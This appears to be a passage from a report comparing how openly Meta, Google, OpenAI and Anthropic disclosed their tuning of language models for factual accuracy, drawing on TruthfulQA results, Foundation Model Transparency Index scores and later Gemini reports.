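| Parameters | Llama 2 after pre-training | Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 33.29% | 57.04% |
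| 13 billion | 41.86% | 62.18% |
| 34 billion | 43.45% | 67.20% |
| 70 billion | 50.18% | 64.14% |

Tuning improved scores at every model size, and the tuned 34-billion-parameter model scored higher than the largest one. The table doesn't separate the effects of SFT and RLHF, and Meta didn't report truthfulness results for each round. TruthfulQA covers popular myths, so it is a weak test of accuracy on obscure dates or attribution.

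ChatGPT scored 78.46 percent on the same test, well above every Llama 2-Chat model, although OpenAI had published far less than Meta about its tuning. A detailed account of tuning lets other people find the likely causes of a model's errors, such as the missing accuracy score in Meta's rule, but it doesn't imply that the model is accurate.

Meta did not publish its SFT examples or preference comparisons, but it released the weights (the trained parameters) of three of Llama 2's four sizes, so outsiders could run tests that Meta had left out. Tian and colleagues, for example, retrained Llama 2 with rewards for accuracy and counted its true and false claims. Nobody outside Google could do this with Gemini Pro or Ultra.

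### Gemini 1.0, item by item

The table compares what Meta, Google and OpenAI disclosed about each part of their tuning. "Partly" means the laboratory named or outlined the part without giving the details needed to repeat it.

| Item | Llama 2 | Gemini, December report | Gemini, revised report | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of SFT examples | Stated | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Number of comparisons | Stated | Absent | Absent | Absent |
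| Sources of the tuning data | Stated | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Form of the reward model | Stated | Stated | Partly | Partly |
| Rule for combining scores | Stated | Partly | Absent | Absent |
| Reinforcement learning algorithm | Stated | Absent | Absent | Stated |
| Instructions to raters | Partly | Absent | Partly | Partly |
| How it tuned for accuracy | Partly | Partly | Absent | Stated |
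| Prompts used to test accuracy | Stated | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Effect of tuning for accuracy alone | Absent | Stated | Stated | Partly |
| Separate effects of SFT and RLHF | Partly | Absent | Partly | Absent |

For several of the "partly" entries for Gemini, Google disclosed very little. In December it mentioned a weighted sum but did not give the weights. In the revised report it named the qualities that raters judged but did not include their instructions. Its only result on adding RLHF to SFT concerns images.

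Google did better than Meta in one respect, its choice of comparison. It compared two tuned versions of Gemini Pro, one with its factuality work and one without, while Meta compared its finished chat models with pre-trained ones. Google's comparison is better evidence of what tuning for accuracy achieved, although readers can't repeat it.

The revised report explains the general stages of tuning much more fully, but its section on factuality omits the December statement that Google "elicited these desired behaviors" with targeted SFT data and RLHF. The revision's results show that the factuality tuning worked, but readers can only guess from the section on post-training that it involved SFT and RLHF. The December statement fills this gap if Google used the same method for both sets of results.

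A developer who wants to copy the method needs the undisclosed data sizes and reward weights. Someone deciding whether to trust Gemini's answers would learn more from the test prompts and the rate of false hedges, which are also missing.

### GPT-4 and Claude 2

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gives no data sizes, but it names PPO as the reinforcement learning algorithm. It also describes an additional safety reward, for which GPT-4 itself graded answers against a written rubric. The grade rewarded both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. OpenAI printed an example rubric but published nothing as specific about how people judged accuracy. However, its account of how GPT-4 corrected its own closed-domain errors is more detailed than anything Google published on factuality data.

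Claude 2 is harder to place in the table because Anthropic spread its disclosure over several documents. In the July 2023 model card, Anthropic named RLHF and Constitutional AI as training methods and said that tuning data came partly from crowd workers and from users who had chosen to share it, but gave no totals. It had already published papers on both methods, some of the human feedback data it used for Claude, and the written principles it trained Claude to follow.

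Anthropic had published data on helpfulness and harmlessness, so readers could inspect real examples of its comparisons, which they couldn't do for Gemini or for the comparisons Meta collected. But they couldn't tell how much of Claude 2's tuning data those examples represented, or whether Anthropic's older papers still described its method. The published data also didn't explain how Anthropic trained Claude to admit ignorance.

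### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to score such disclosures. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs it with researchers at other universities. In its first two editions, each developer received one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators it satisfied. The indicators covered the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use.

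For the first edition of Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in October 2023, the researchers searched for public information themselves. For the second (2024), they asked 19 companies to submit reports, and 14 agreed. Google submitted one for Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

| Developer | October 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 (Llama 2) | 60 (Llama 2) |
| Anthropic | 36 (Claude 2) | 51 (Claude 3) |
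| OpenAI | 48 (GPT-4) | 49 (GPT-4) |
| Google | 40 (PaLM 2) | 47 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |
| Average of all developers | 37 | 58 |

Google scored slightly above average in the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Wladawsky-Berger (2024) summarizes. By May 2024, its score had risen 7 points but was 11 points below the average. StarCoder, a programming model from an open research project, had the top score, 85. CIO Dive noted that IBM's Granite also scored higher than the models from Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

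Part of the general rise came from the new procedure. On average, each company's report disclosed previously unpublished information on almost 17 indicators. A company could therefore gain points by answering the researchers' questions, even if it had explained nothing new when it released its model.

The totals are also a poor measure of disclosure about tuning for accuracy. One indicator covers whether a developer disclosed all the stages of training, and another covers the objective of each stage. Most of the others cover topics such as energy use, copyright, usage policies and the number of users. A developer could score well without publishing any evidence that its model indicates when it lacks an answer. The 13-point gap between Llama 2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra is therefore consistent with Meta's fuller account of its training recipe but doesn't measure how much fuller that account is.

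*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) has a group of indicators for data labor, including whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for this work. In both versions of the Gemini report, Google says it pays data workers at least a local living wage, but gives no amounts or countries. The workers' time and training also affect accuracy, because a rater with two minutes for each answer can't check many facts.

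The index also found that companies disclosed little about how well their mitigations worked. Google's before-and-after comparison for factuality is one of the few such disclosures, but the index's total score does not reflect how useful that comparison is.

### Google in the December 2025 edition

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reported that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 since the previous edition. The researchers had revised the indicators and scored a different group of companies, so the fall doesn't by itself show that each company had become more secretive. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google helped found, ranked in the middle.

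Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* records Google's answers and the researchers' decisions. Google earned points on 5 of the first 20 indicators, which concern data. It earned them for naming its web crawler and opt-out method, telling users when their data is used to train models, disclosing the sources and the purpose of its synthetic data, and giving its reasons for processing data.

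Google received no points for the items closest to human tuning data:

- **Sources of new human-made data.** Google declined to name any, citing safety and security.
- **Instructions for making the data.** Google cited a guideline that calls for giving workers "verified instructions", but not the instructions themselves.
- **Workers' pay, location and protections.** Google described its general practices, including pay above the local living wage, without details for the people who worked on its flagship model.
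- **Amount of data.** Google answered that it does not disclose this.

The last of these required little precision. For text, an answer such as "4 trillion tokens" would have been enough, although the developer also had to give amounts for images and other kinds of data.

In the answers on synthetic data, Stanford CRFM quotes Google as saying that it used models from the Gemini 1.5 and 2.X families to generate data. For the reward model and reinforcement learning, Google obtained prompts by having models interact with each other. It also used its own procedures to collect a representative sample of answers to train the reward model. This is slightly more detail than Google gave in the Gemini 1.0 report, where it said only that the way it sampled candidate answers made a great difference.

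### Factuality in later Gemini reports

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) says in its section on factuality that work on Gemini 1.5 concentrated on knowledge of the world and on answers faithful to the text in a prompt. These match two of the three behaviors from December 2023, accuracy without a source and attribution. The section does not mention the third, hedging when a prompt is unanswerable.

| Behavior | Measure for Gemini 1.0 | Tests named in the Gemini 2.5 factuality section |
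|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a source | Inaccuracy rate | SimpleQA |
| Attribution | AIS | FACTS Grounding and the Vectara Hallucination Leaderboard |
| Hedging | Hedging accuracy | None |

Vectara's leaderboard publicly ranks models by how often they add unsupported information when they summarize a document. Unlike the private test sets for Gemini 1.0, all three tests let readers compare Google's models with those of other companies.

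That is a real improvement, but the section does not compare versions with and without factuality tuning, so a higher score than Gemini 1.5's could come from better pre-training, tuning or both.

The focus had also shifted toward search. Google trained Gemini 2.0 to call tools such as Google Search, and Gemini 2.5 to alternate between searching and reasoning. For a question with several parts, the model can search, read the results, search again with a more specific query and check its answer. It still has to detect when the results don't contain an answer.

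Google reports using the model itself to help with quality control and putting more computing power into reinforcement learning. Some rewards came from answers that software can verify, and others from models that assess responses. The report gives no counts of examples or comparisons. As evidence of progress, Google says that 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash both gained more than 120 points over their 1.5 counterparts in a public ranking based on users' preferences, but its own figures show gains of 122 for Pro and 111 for Flash. Such a ranking doesn't measure accuracy separately from the other qualities users prefer.

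The missing hedging measure matters more because the rewards changed. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers made the models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested less likely to decline unanswerable questions. It is unknown whether it did the same to Gemini 2.5, although 2.5 Pro almost never declined a question in SimpleQA Verified.

The November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro followed the same pattern. Its main results table included SimpleQA Verified and the wider FACTS suite, but had no separate row for false premises or for questions that a supplied text can't answer.

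### Reasons for withholding details

OpenAI left the size, data and training method of GPT-4 out of its technical report, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Google cited security in its answers to the transparency index, arguing that detailed information about training data could help attackers reconstruct the data, extract private information or plant harmful material in it.

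The concern about planted material is reasonable for web pages, because an attacker who knows that a developer will collect a particular site could edit it first. The concern applies less to contractors' comparisons, which outsiders can't edit, although naming a contractor might make that company a target. It is even harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing that a developer used 30,000 SFT examples instead of 300,000. Google gave no security reason for withholding the amount of data, and that number would probably help a competitor more than an attacker.

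Publishing reward weights or test prompts involves a more serious trade-off. Someone who knew exactly how a reward model scored safety might find it easier to write prompts that get around it. If Google published its whole hedging set, developers could train on it and the scores would become meaningless. FACTS Grounding addressed that problem by publishing only half of its examples.

Meta was open about how it tuned Llama 2, hoping that other researchers could then reproduce the tuning and improve the models' safety. Stanford CRFM recommends that developers publish a transparency report for every major model, in line with voluntary codes from the White House and the G7.

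Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model in 2025. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the card "meager". According to Fortune, he saw the late and thin documentation as part of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". Google replied that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate" and that it would publish a fuller technical report. It published the Gemini 2.5 report in June 2025, but the section on post-training is only two paragraphs long.

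Bankston's complaint concerned safety evaluations, so it doesn't directly address factuality tuning. The revised Gemini 1.0 report omits the statement about targeted SFT data and RLHF. Security can't explain the omission, because Google published the statement in December 2023 and the first version of the report is still on arXiv. Google may have considered the statement redundant after adding a section on post-training.
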